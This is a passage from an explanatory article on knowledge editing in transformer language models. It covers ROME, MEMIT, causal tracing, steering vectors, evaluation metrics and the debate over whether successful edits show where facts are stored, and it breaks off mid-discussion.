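# Knowledge editing as a way to understand and control language models

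## What it means to edit a language model

Knowledge editing means making a small, targeted change to a trained language model so that it outputs a different fact, or behaves differently in one respect, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. In the standard example, from 2022, researchers edited a model so that it generated text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

One reason to edit a model is to control what it says. Facts go out of date, training data contain errors, and a developer may want to correct a single answer without paying to retrain the model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that a method for correcting errors can just as easily insert false statements. The other reason is to explain how the model works. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether,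 if changing one matrix makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in a different city, that shows the matrix held the fact. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what a model consists of.

### One sentence on its way through a model

A language model takes a text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. A good model gives "Paris" the highest probability. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer name such as "Eiffel" may be split into several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models share this design, called the transformer.

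Each token has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for one layer is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. At the final word "of", it can draw on the vectors the model has built at "Eiffel" and "Tower". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It computes W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are bias vectors, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The vectors the model computes for a particular text are its activations.

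GPT-type models work from left to right, so a position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the words after "Tower" don't affect how the model processes "Tower". Whatever a layer adds at that position has to work for any sentence that begins with "The Eiffel Tower", so a change there can affect answers about the tower's height or architect as well as its location.

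Work on fact editing usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where an edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. But they report that sentences leading from the Space Needle to Seattle and from Seattle to the Space Needle need separate edits, although a person would count them as one fact.

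### Weights, activations or an attached memory

An edit to the weights persists in the saved file and in every copy of that file. The model uses the altered matrix when processing every prompt, including prompts unrelated to Paris or Rome.

An edit to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. The most common kind is steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write it as h + αv, where v is the added direction and α its strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as formal and informal ones, and subtracting one average from the other. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a rank-one change to a weight matrix, the simplest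 kind of weight edit, acts like steering because it also adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, in an amount that depends on the input.

An editor can also leave the original model unchanged and attach a memory to it. GRACE, for example, keeps its edits in a separate store of keys and values. When a prompt comes close enough to a stored key, the stored value changes the computation, and deleting the entry undoes the edit. But if a reworded prompt falls too far from the key, the model gives its old answer.

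Retraining also changes weights, but nobody chooses which ones; the training procedure adjusts them wherever that lowers the error over a large body of examples. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, lies between editing and retraining, and papers on editing often use fine-tuning on a single fact as a baseline for comparison. Prompting changes neither weights nor memory. Writing "Assume that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" alters the activations, but only by giving the model different text, and the effect ends when that text is gone.

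### Scoring an edit

Three measures recur in almost every paper, under varying names.

| Measure | Example prompt after the edit | Wanted answer | Also called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome | efficacy, reliability |
| Generalization | You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Rome | paraphrase score, generality |
| Specificity | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris | locality, neighborhood score |

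None of them covers ripple effects, which are the other answers that should change when the fact changes, such as which country someone must travel to in order to visit the tower.

Papers differ in how strictly they define a successful edit. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new object has become more probable than the old one. An edit from Paris to Rome would pass even if the model gave Rome 3 percent, Paris 2 percent and London 40 percent. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) requires the new answer to be the most probable, and *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the metrics have the same name.

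Specificity scores depend heavily on which unedited facts are tested. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives "What is the capital of France?" as a typical test question, to which the model should answer Paris before and after the edit. Meng and colleagues found that questions about randomly chosen facts can miss serious damage. On one such question set, zsRE, every editor they tried on GPT-2 XL scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent for specificity, compared with 24.2 percent for the unedited model. Their own set, CounterFact, uses prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the edited fact's original object. For example, if an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris, the Louvre is a neighbouring subject because it is also in Paris. On CounterFact, plain fine-tuning of one layer lowered specificity from 78.1 to 40.4 percent.

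The same experiment shows why a single overall score can mislead. Plain fine-tuning reached 100 percent edit success and 87.9 percent generalization, at that large cost to the neighbours. A version with a cap on how far each weight could move kept specificity at 70.3 percent, but its generalization was only 48.7 percent. Meng and colleagues combine the three measures in a harmonic mean, which punishes a low value in any of them, and the two methods came out at 65.1 and 66.9, nearly equal for opposite failings. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) has a similar case from models that choose between actions. Two interventions on the model Qwen3-8B had net gains of 40 and 39, yet they differed by seven in how many decisions they moved to another wrong action. (With p = 0.189, that difference may be chance.)

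Current editors still trade generalization against specificity. In the comparisons in *ALOE*, the 2022 method of Meng and colleagues generalizes on Qwen3-8B only when its specificity is at or below 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *ALOE*'s own editor has the opposite weakness. Its generalization is between 0.217 and 0.472, below that of the best older method on each model. *KLOD* (2026), another editor, has the highest specificity in its comparison after 3,000 successive edits but loses some generalization. Its specificity on CounterFact is still only 44.75 percent for one model and 29.45 percent for another.

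### What a successful edit is evidence for

If an edit does well on all three measures, someone might make a control claim, that the change produces the behaviour. They might make a location claim, that the behaviour depends on where they made the change, or a mechanism claim, that the model works in the way that inspired the edit. Meng and colleagues went as far as the mechanism claim, writing that their results suggested an accurate understanding of where and how a model stores facts.

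To claim that an edit controls a model's behaviour, researchers need to show little more than that the edit works. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the kind of evidence behind them, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers alter some activations and the model refuses more often, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. The narrower claim may be enough for a developer who only wants the right answer, provided the tests resemble the intended use.

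Testing a claim about location requires comparing the chosen place with others. The natural test is to make the same kind of edit at another or a random place. The claim gains support if this comparison edit fails or does clearly worse. Similarly, Barez and colleagues recommend disabling the suspected part and comparing the loss with that from disabling random parts of matched size. An edit without such comparisons does not show whether the chosen place was necessary, whether it was the best one, or whether edits work better where the localization evidence is stronger, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out. The comparison must also be fair, since an edit that fails at a random place because it was not optimized there is weak evidence about that place. If well-made edits succeed in many places, as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness, success at any one of them is no longer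 evidence for that location.

Claims about mechanism are harder to support, because different internal changes can produce the same output. Venkatesh and Kurapath give an algebraic reason. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output scores is roughly Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to changes in each direction. If the scores are insensitive to some direction w, so that Jw = 0, then J(v + w) = Jv, and v + w steers exactly as v does. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which vector, if either, is the model's own representation of formality or honesty. Their experiments support this conclusion. In one, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but had nearly the same measured effect. The effects would also be similar if neither vector changed sentiment much, so the algebra is the stronger support for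 the conclusion.

A correct prediction about behaviour that the edit was not designed to produce can support a claim about mechanism. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a setting where such predictions are possible. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the activation at a written state to flip this bit, left the visible text unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model uses that activation as its record of the state, the next state should be the one the next move produces from the altered value.

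On test items where the original and altered values lead to different results, the model gave the predicted next state 80 percent of the time under one set of rules and 91 percent under another. Edits of the same rank in random directions produced it about 2 percent of the time. When the researchers substituted a different next move, the answer tended to change to match, which would not have happened if the edit merely pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

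Shih and colleagues then tried a common steering method in the first of these settings. It produced the target next state on 64 percent of new examples, not far below the 80 percent. But at most about 13 percent of the added vector (by squared length) lay in the directions that the successful state edit had used. They also steered Llama-3.1-8B on translation from English to Spanish and Qwen2.5-7B on putting verbs into the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with correct examples of the task and with scrambled ones. When the vectors were shortened to that typical length, they had almost no effect. So these vectors control the answer, but they do not recreate, at that layer, the activation the model normally uses for the task. The researchers tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering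 worked there, so it is unclear how common this is.

Fact edits allow a similar check. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. They then applied the model's final scoring matrix to the residual stream at each layer to find where an answer first scored highest. Before the edit, "South", the first word of "South Africa", did so at layer 42. After it, "Germany" already scored highest at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored fact with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is one example from a demonstration of a software tool, but testing this kind of prediction can show that a claim about mechanism is wrong even when every edit produces the intended answer.

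An explanation of how a network works can make correct predictions and still have plausible rivals. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks, far simpler than a language model, trained on group operations, a generalized form of arithmetic. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks learned. Others called it incomplete in 2024 and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations had captured only part of the algorithm.

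If researchers plant a fault in a model themselves, they know its cause in advance and can check a proposed explanation against it, rather than settle for the most plausible one. But a planted fault may be simpler and easier to find than any fault that ordinary training produces.

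## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome: the first fact edits guided by localization

Training determined where GPT-2 stored the Eiffel Tower's location, so researchers who wanted to edit this fact first had to guess where to look. They guessed the MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights and whose role was still poorly understood.

### The MLP layer as a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table with soft matches. In the formula W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, they treat each row of W₁ as a key, a pattern that the incoming vector h matches to some degree. The match determines one number after σ, and that number sets how much of the corresponding column of W₂, the value, is added to the output. A neuron is then one key together with its value.

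They tested the idea on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly surface features in the lower layers, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and more often involved subject matter in the upper layers, such as television shows.

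The values were harder to interpret. In the top layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed its key's best-matching text up to 3.5 percent of the time. Chance would give 0.0004 percent, but matches were still rare, and they almost never occurred in the lower ten layers. A typical text also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value.

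In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for individual neurons that express individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is __", they raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured how strongly the probability of "Dublin" responded at each step, and added up the results. They kept the neurons with high totals for most wordings of the fact and called them knowledge neurons. They found an average of 4.13 per fact among BERT's 36,864 neurons, but they had adjusted a threshold until the average fell between two and five.

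Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only because they were highly active had almost no effect. To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' values and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4 percent of attempts, compared with none when they rewrote the same number of random neurons.

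That comparison is weaker than it looks. A random neuron may be barely active on the prompt, so rewriting its value would change almost nothing, whatever it stores. Most of the knowledge neurons were also in the topmost layers, where adding a large multiple of a word's vector to any active neuron's value would probably make that word more likely. Rewriting other highly active neurons would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

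When Meng and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 XL, it raised edit success only from 22.2 to 28.7 percent. They kept the idea of a memory but treated the whole layer, rather than the single neuron, as its unit. The key is the whole vector k = σ(W₁h + b₁), which the matrix W₂ maps to a value. Benz and colleagues point out that this per-layer reading allows infinitely many keys, whereas the per-neuron reading has one key for each neuron. The per-neuron reading is still used, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

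### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

To find out which parts of the model matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing. They spoil the input and then measure how much of the right answer returns when one activation regains its original value. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* has an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and save every activation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
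2. Run it again, adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run it a third time with the same noise, but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with the value from the normal run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3. The difference is the indirect effect of that activation. Repeat this for every token and layer.

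Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. They repeated each trace with ten samples of noise. The table gives the average probability of the right answer at the places where restoring activations helped most.

| Restored activations | Place of the largest average effect | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (noised subject) | | 8.5% |
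| One residual-stream vector within the subject | Last subject token, around layer 15 | 15.0% |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 15.0% |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 16.5% |
| All (normal run) | | 27.0% |

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model computes its answer there, but the effect inside the subject was new. When a GPT-type model processes "Needle", it can't yet use the words "is in the city of", but a single vector at that position still recovered 6.5 of the 18.5 percentage points that the noise had removed. Picking the best layer for each fact separately raised the average to 19.5 percent. Picking a maximum always inflates an average somewhat, but the increase also suggests that the effect peaks at different layers for different facts.

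A restored vector might help only because it identifies the building for later layers. Meng and colleagues got evidence on this by restoring a vector at the subject's last token while holding all MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Vectors from low layers lost most of their effect, but vectors from higher layers kept theirs. So the answer depends on something the MLP layers in between do to the subject's vector. Meng and colleagues interpreted this as retrieving facts, but it could partly be assembling a name from its pieces, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

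The pattern held under several changes to the procedure. It appeared with other kinds of noise, provided the noise was strong enough, and when the researchers also corrupted the word after the subject. It also appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, though at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect than in GPT-2, and Meng and colleagues acknowledged that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those models.

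Some facts did not fit the pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi". Benz and colleagues found in 2026 that the wording of the prompt also matters. Tracing in GPT-2 XL pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". If a fact were stored at one layer, rephrasing the prompt should not change which layer tracing points to. These are only a few examples, but they include the location of the Eiffel Tower, the fact that made the method famous.

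The tracing results also left open which weights to edit. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer had a negligible effect on average, which is why the table reports blocks of ten layers. Tracing also examines activations rather than weights, so it can show that a vector carries useful information by layer 15, but not which weights put it there.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues chose the MLP in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect, and asked whether they could write an arbitrary fact into it. They called their method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

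Write W for the matrix W₂ of that layer. Suppose that W already stores many pairs of keys and values, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. It stores them imperfectly, so that WK is as close to V as a single matrix can make it, measured by squared error. The new fact is one more pair, k* and v*. The new matrix W′ should return v* exactly and otherwise stay as close to the old pairs as possible:

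minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

Since W was the best matrix without the constraint, the derivative of the squared error is zero there, which gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. With the constraint, the same calculation has an extra term containing an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which nobody knows. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is

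(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement W′k* = v* then fixes Λ as (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the finished edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the layer should return for the subject and the value it returns now. The rest of the formula determines what fraction of this difference is added to the layer's output for each key. For k*, the full difference is added. For another key k, the fraction is k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which is zero if the two keys are orthogonal under the inner product defined by C⁻¹.

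Three ingredients remain:

- **The key k\*.** The researchers run the model on short random texts that end with "Eiffel Tower", read off the vector after σ at the last token of the name, and average it. In the final version they used 20 such texts, ten with five tokens before the name and ten with ten. Using the bare name instead lowered the combined score from 89.2 to 86.1.
- **The matrix C.** They collect 100,000 key vectors from tokens in Wikipedia articles and average kkᵀ over them. The scale of C doesn't matter, because it cancels in the formula. The sample includes every kind of token, not just names.
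- **The value v\*.** They search for it by gradient descent. They replace the layer's output at the end of "Eiffel Tower" with a trial vector z and adjust z, for at most 20 steps, until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.

The whole edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

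As a two-dimensional example of the formula, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The old matrix returns (1, 0) for k*, so the difference v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, and the new matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

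The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k*, so the edit doesn't change its output. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k* by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 times (−1, 1). If the Louvre's key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, the Louvre's output shifts in the same direction as the tower's, but by less. Meng and colleagues included neighbouring subjects in their test set partly for this reason, expecting them to lie close to the edited subject and to show the most unintended change after a linear edit.

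With C as the identity, the two components of a key are uncorrelated. If both off-diagonal entries of C are instead 0.6, keys with a large first component tend to have a large second one. Then C⁻¹k* = (1.5625, −0.9375) and the denominator is 1.5625. A key (a, b) now receives a − 0.6b of the difference, whereas an edit that ignored the correlation would give it a. The average of a² is 1, and the average of (a − 0.6b)² is 1 − 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64, so using C cuts the average squared disturbance by 36%.

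ROME reduces the change to other keys only on average. The key (0.6, 0.8), which is typical of these data, now moves by only 0.12 of the difference, to (0.48, 0.92). But the key (0, 1), which the first edit left untouched, moves to (0.6, 0.4). ROME therefore protects keys that are common in a sample of Wikipedia text better than keys that are rare in it.

This algebra does not require W to contain facts. The same formula follows if the only goal is to change the output for k* while disturbing the outputs for typical keys as little as possible. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) observes that any linear map can count as an associative memory and, on that basis, applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

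### What the edited models generated

CounterFact contains 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two paraphrases of it, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, and some openings for longer texts. The statements are false so that a high score can't come from facts the model already had. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with fine-tuning one MLP layer, with and without a cap on the weight change, and with MEND, a separate network that learns to turn the error on a new fact into a weight change. The scores are percentages.

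| Editor | GPT-2 XL: success | Generalization | Specificity | GPT-J: success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 94.3 | 57.7 | 45.0 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 88.6 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 93.6 | 79.4 |

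ROME was the only editor tested that did well on every metric, an advance over fine-tuning. On GPT-J, plain fine-tuning gave the wrong preference for nearly 90 percent of the neighbouring subjects, while ROME reduced the share with the right preference by less than four percentage points.

Meng and colleagues also reported how much more probable the new object was than the old one, which these percentages do not measure. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new object led by 94.4 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit. On paraphrases it led by 32.8 points, compared with 46.6 for plain fine-tuning. So the ROME edit usually carried over to new wordings, but much more weakly.

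The most striking results were in the longer texts. After the Eiffel Tower edit, GPT-J answered a question about how to get there from Berlin by describing a train journey to Rome, and it placed the tower across from the Vatican. GPT-2 XL put it across from St. Peter's Basilica. None of these sentences resembles the one used for the edit. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island was surrounded by "the stunning Loch Lomond".

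When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game in one text as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this essence drift, where the subject gains a new property but loses part of its original identity. They saw less of it in GPT-J.

Fifteen volunteers compared texts from ROME and capped fine-tuning for 50 inserted facts. They found ROME's texts much more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic fluency score had missed. Meng and colleagues also warned that an edited model fills in plausible details with no basis in evidence. *But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post based on tests with GPT-2 and GPT-J, calls the ROME paper one of the most influential in its community and reports that many people there were surprised to hear of the method's limitations.

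### From one fact to ten thousand

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and each new edit can disturb the ones before it. On GPT-J it worked well for up to ten facts in a row and began to deteriorate at 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts thousands of facts at once.

They changed the equation first. A matrix cannot in general satisfy thousands of exact constraints, so MEMIT treats the new pairs like the old ones and minimizes the squared error over both. If K₁ contains the new keys and R the differences between the wanted and the current outputs, the change to W is

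Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much weight the old associations get; 15,000 is a typical choice. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity and the same single edit, the output for k* moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), only halfway to the target. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), both methods try to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones, and the main difference is that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an approximation. Meng and colleagues suspected that the exact constraint is why ROME generalizes better when there are only a few edits.

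MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing with the MLPs disabled suggested that layers 3 to 8 take part in recalling facts. For each new fact, MEMIT searches for a residual stream vector after layer 8, at the subject's last token, that makes the model produce the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to supply about a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 supplies the remainder. Spreading the edit this way keeps the change to each matrix small, and earlier work on fine-tuning had found that small changes do less damage.

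After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 98.9 percent edit success, 88.6 percent generalization and 73.7 percent specificity. Specificity had been 83.5 percent before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50 percent on all three, roughly what choosing at random between the old object and the new one would give. Fine-tuning reached 99.4 percent edit success, but its specificity was 46.9 percent and the model's text became badly repetitive. On GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, MEMIT's scores were only a little lower than on GPT-J. Researchers later took up the damage from long series of edits as a separate problem, which methods such as AlphaEdit try to solve.

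Like ROME, MEMIT needs a separate edit for each direction of a fact. Some relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, were hard to change for every method in the comparison.

### Where the facts were supposed to be

Meng and colleagues inferred a mechanism from the traces. MLP layers in the middle of the model receive a vector that identifies the subject and add stored properties of the subject to that vector. The additions accumulate at the subject's last token, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also proposed that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well. They presented this as a hypothesis and used ROME to test it, but in their conclusion they wrote that they had revealed "a localized site for factual knowledge".

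The evidence fully supports the control claim. Changing one matrix makes the model assign the new object a higher probability than the old one, usually under other wordings too, with modest damage to neighbouring facts.

Meng and colleagues based their claim about location on the traces and one comparison edit. They fine-tuned the attention weights of layer 33, at the centre of the late attention effect, on 350 false statements. The model often learned to repeat the statement, and facts about similar subjects stayed intact, but the new fact almost never carried over to paraphrases. When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, this model still called it a symbol of France. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLP site governs knowing a fact, while the attention site governs only saying it.

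But they had changed both the editing method and the location. ROME edited the MLP, while capped fine-tuning edited the attention weights. Capped fine-tuning also generalized poorly when they applied it to an MLP layer (48.7 percent in the table), so the method may explain some of the failure. The best layers they found for fine-tuning also fit the location claim poorly, because all of them were outside the range that tracing had identified. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer was 1 without the cap and 0 with it, and in GPT-J it was 21 without the cap and 0 with it. The experiments therefore partially support the location claim. They show that activations at the subject's last token and the middle MLP layers matter, but not that the facts are stored only there. Later, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared tracing and edit success fact by fact and found almost no relation between them.

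The results give some support to the part of the mechanism that concerns later layers. Nobody optimized the edit for train journeys or for buildings near St. Peter's, so the later layers must have used the new vector as information about the tower in contexts where the training sentence did not help. The evidence on storage is much weaker, because the search for v* had already found an output that makes the model answer "Rome" before W was changed. The formula then makes the layer produce that output, and would do so whether W had previously held "Paris", part of it, or nothing about the tower.

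## Editing facts where tracing says they are not stored

Meng and colleagues used averaged traces to choose a single layer for all of ROME's edits, which in GPT-J was layer 6. But an average can hide large differences between facts. When Peter Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J individually for *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, many had their largest effect far from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a fact's trace shows where GPT-J stores it, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts that trace to layer 6 than for facts that trace to layer 18, but Hase and colleagues found that it did not.

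### 652 facts and nine layers

They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the facts that GPT-J completes correctly, roughly one in three. Then they used ROME to insert each false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time, and computed two numbers for every fact and layer:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_normal − p_noised)

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

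The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns after restoring the normal MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, at the token where this helps most. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability after an edit, divided by the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 2 to 90 percent, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

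At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues fitted regressions to all the layers together, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the figure only to 94.8 percent.

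Layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, but much of that variance probably comes from the last layer, 28, where edits did worse. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little where scores varied more. For capped fine-tuning of a single layer, adding tracing raised the explained variance from 75.6 to 75.8 percent. For ROME's generalization to paraphrases, adding it raised the explained variance from 27.9 to 30.3 percent.

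The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and for a different localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It might arise because GPT-J spreads most facts over so many layers that editing any of them changes part of the fact. To check this, Hase and colleagues looked at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the edit layer alone explained 92.7 percent of the variance, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 92.9 percent.

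### Making the task more like tracing

Tracing tests whether a right answer returns after the subject has been corrupted, whereas a ROME edit starts from a clean prompt and pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Hase and colleagues so designed four other editing tasks and tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and capped fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Their example prompt is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance in rewrite scores from adding tracing results, across the four editors.

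| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Clean | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make "Spain" even more probable | 1.1 points |
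| Fact forcing | Noised subject | Make "Spain" more probable | 3.2 points |

Erasure is the surprising case, because knowing where a fact is stored should help remove it. But the score measures only how improbable the old answer became, not whether someone could still recover the fact another way, which matters when the goal is to delete it.

Only fact forcing produced a noticeable link, and the other tasks suggest that its noised subject is part of the reason. Erasure and amplification push the same answer in opposite directions with similar results, so the direction of the push doesn't explain the link. Injection, reversal and amplification use different answers and also gave similar results, so the choice of answer doesn't explain it either. The noise probably removes information that the model needs, and the edit then has to supply it, just as a restored activation does. With a clean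 prompt nothing is missing, and the edit has to outweigh an answer the model already has. But the noise can't fully explain this, because the link appeared with the two kinds of fine-tuning (2.7 and 3.2 points) and hardly at all with ROME (0.3) or MEMIT (0.9).

Even in fact forcing, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results. With fine-tuning of five layers, tracing alone explained 10.0 percent of the variance, layer alone explained 63.4 percent, and the two together explained only 66.6 percent. Most of what a trace predicts can therefore be predicted from the layer's depth, which is known without tracing. Always editing an early-to-middle layer will work better than using each fact's trace to choose the layer.

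### How an edit can override a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If layers 16 to 20 add something that leads to "Paris", an edited layer 6 or 21 can add something that leads more strongly to "Rome". ROME can do this because its search for v* can find a vector that outweighs what the later layers add. Hase and colleagues still found the hypothesis surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that information must enter at the right depth.

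Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained in more detail how researchers can effectively edit a fact in a layer that plays no part in recalling it. They adapted activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another, by copying only the activation's component along one direction.

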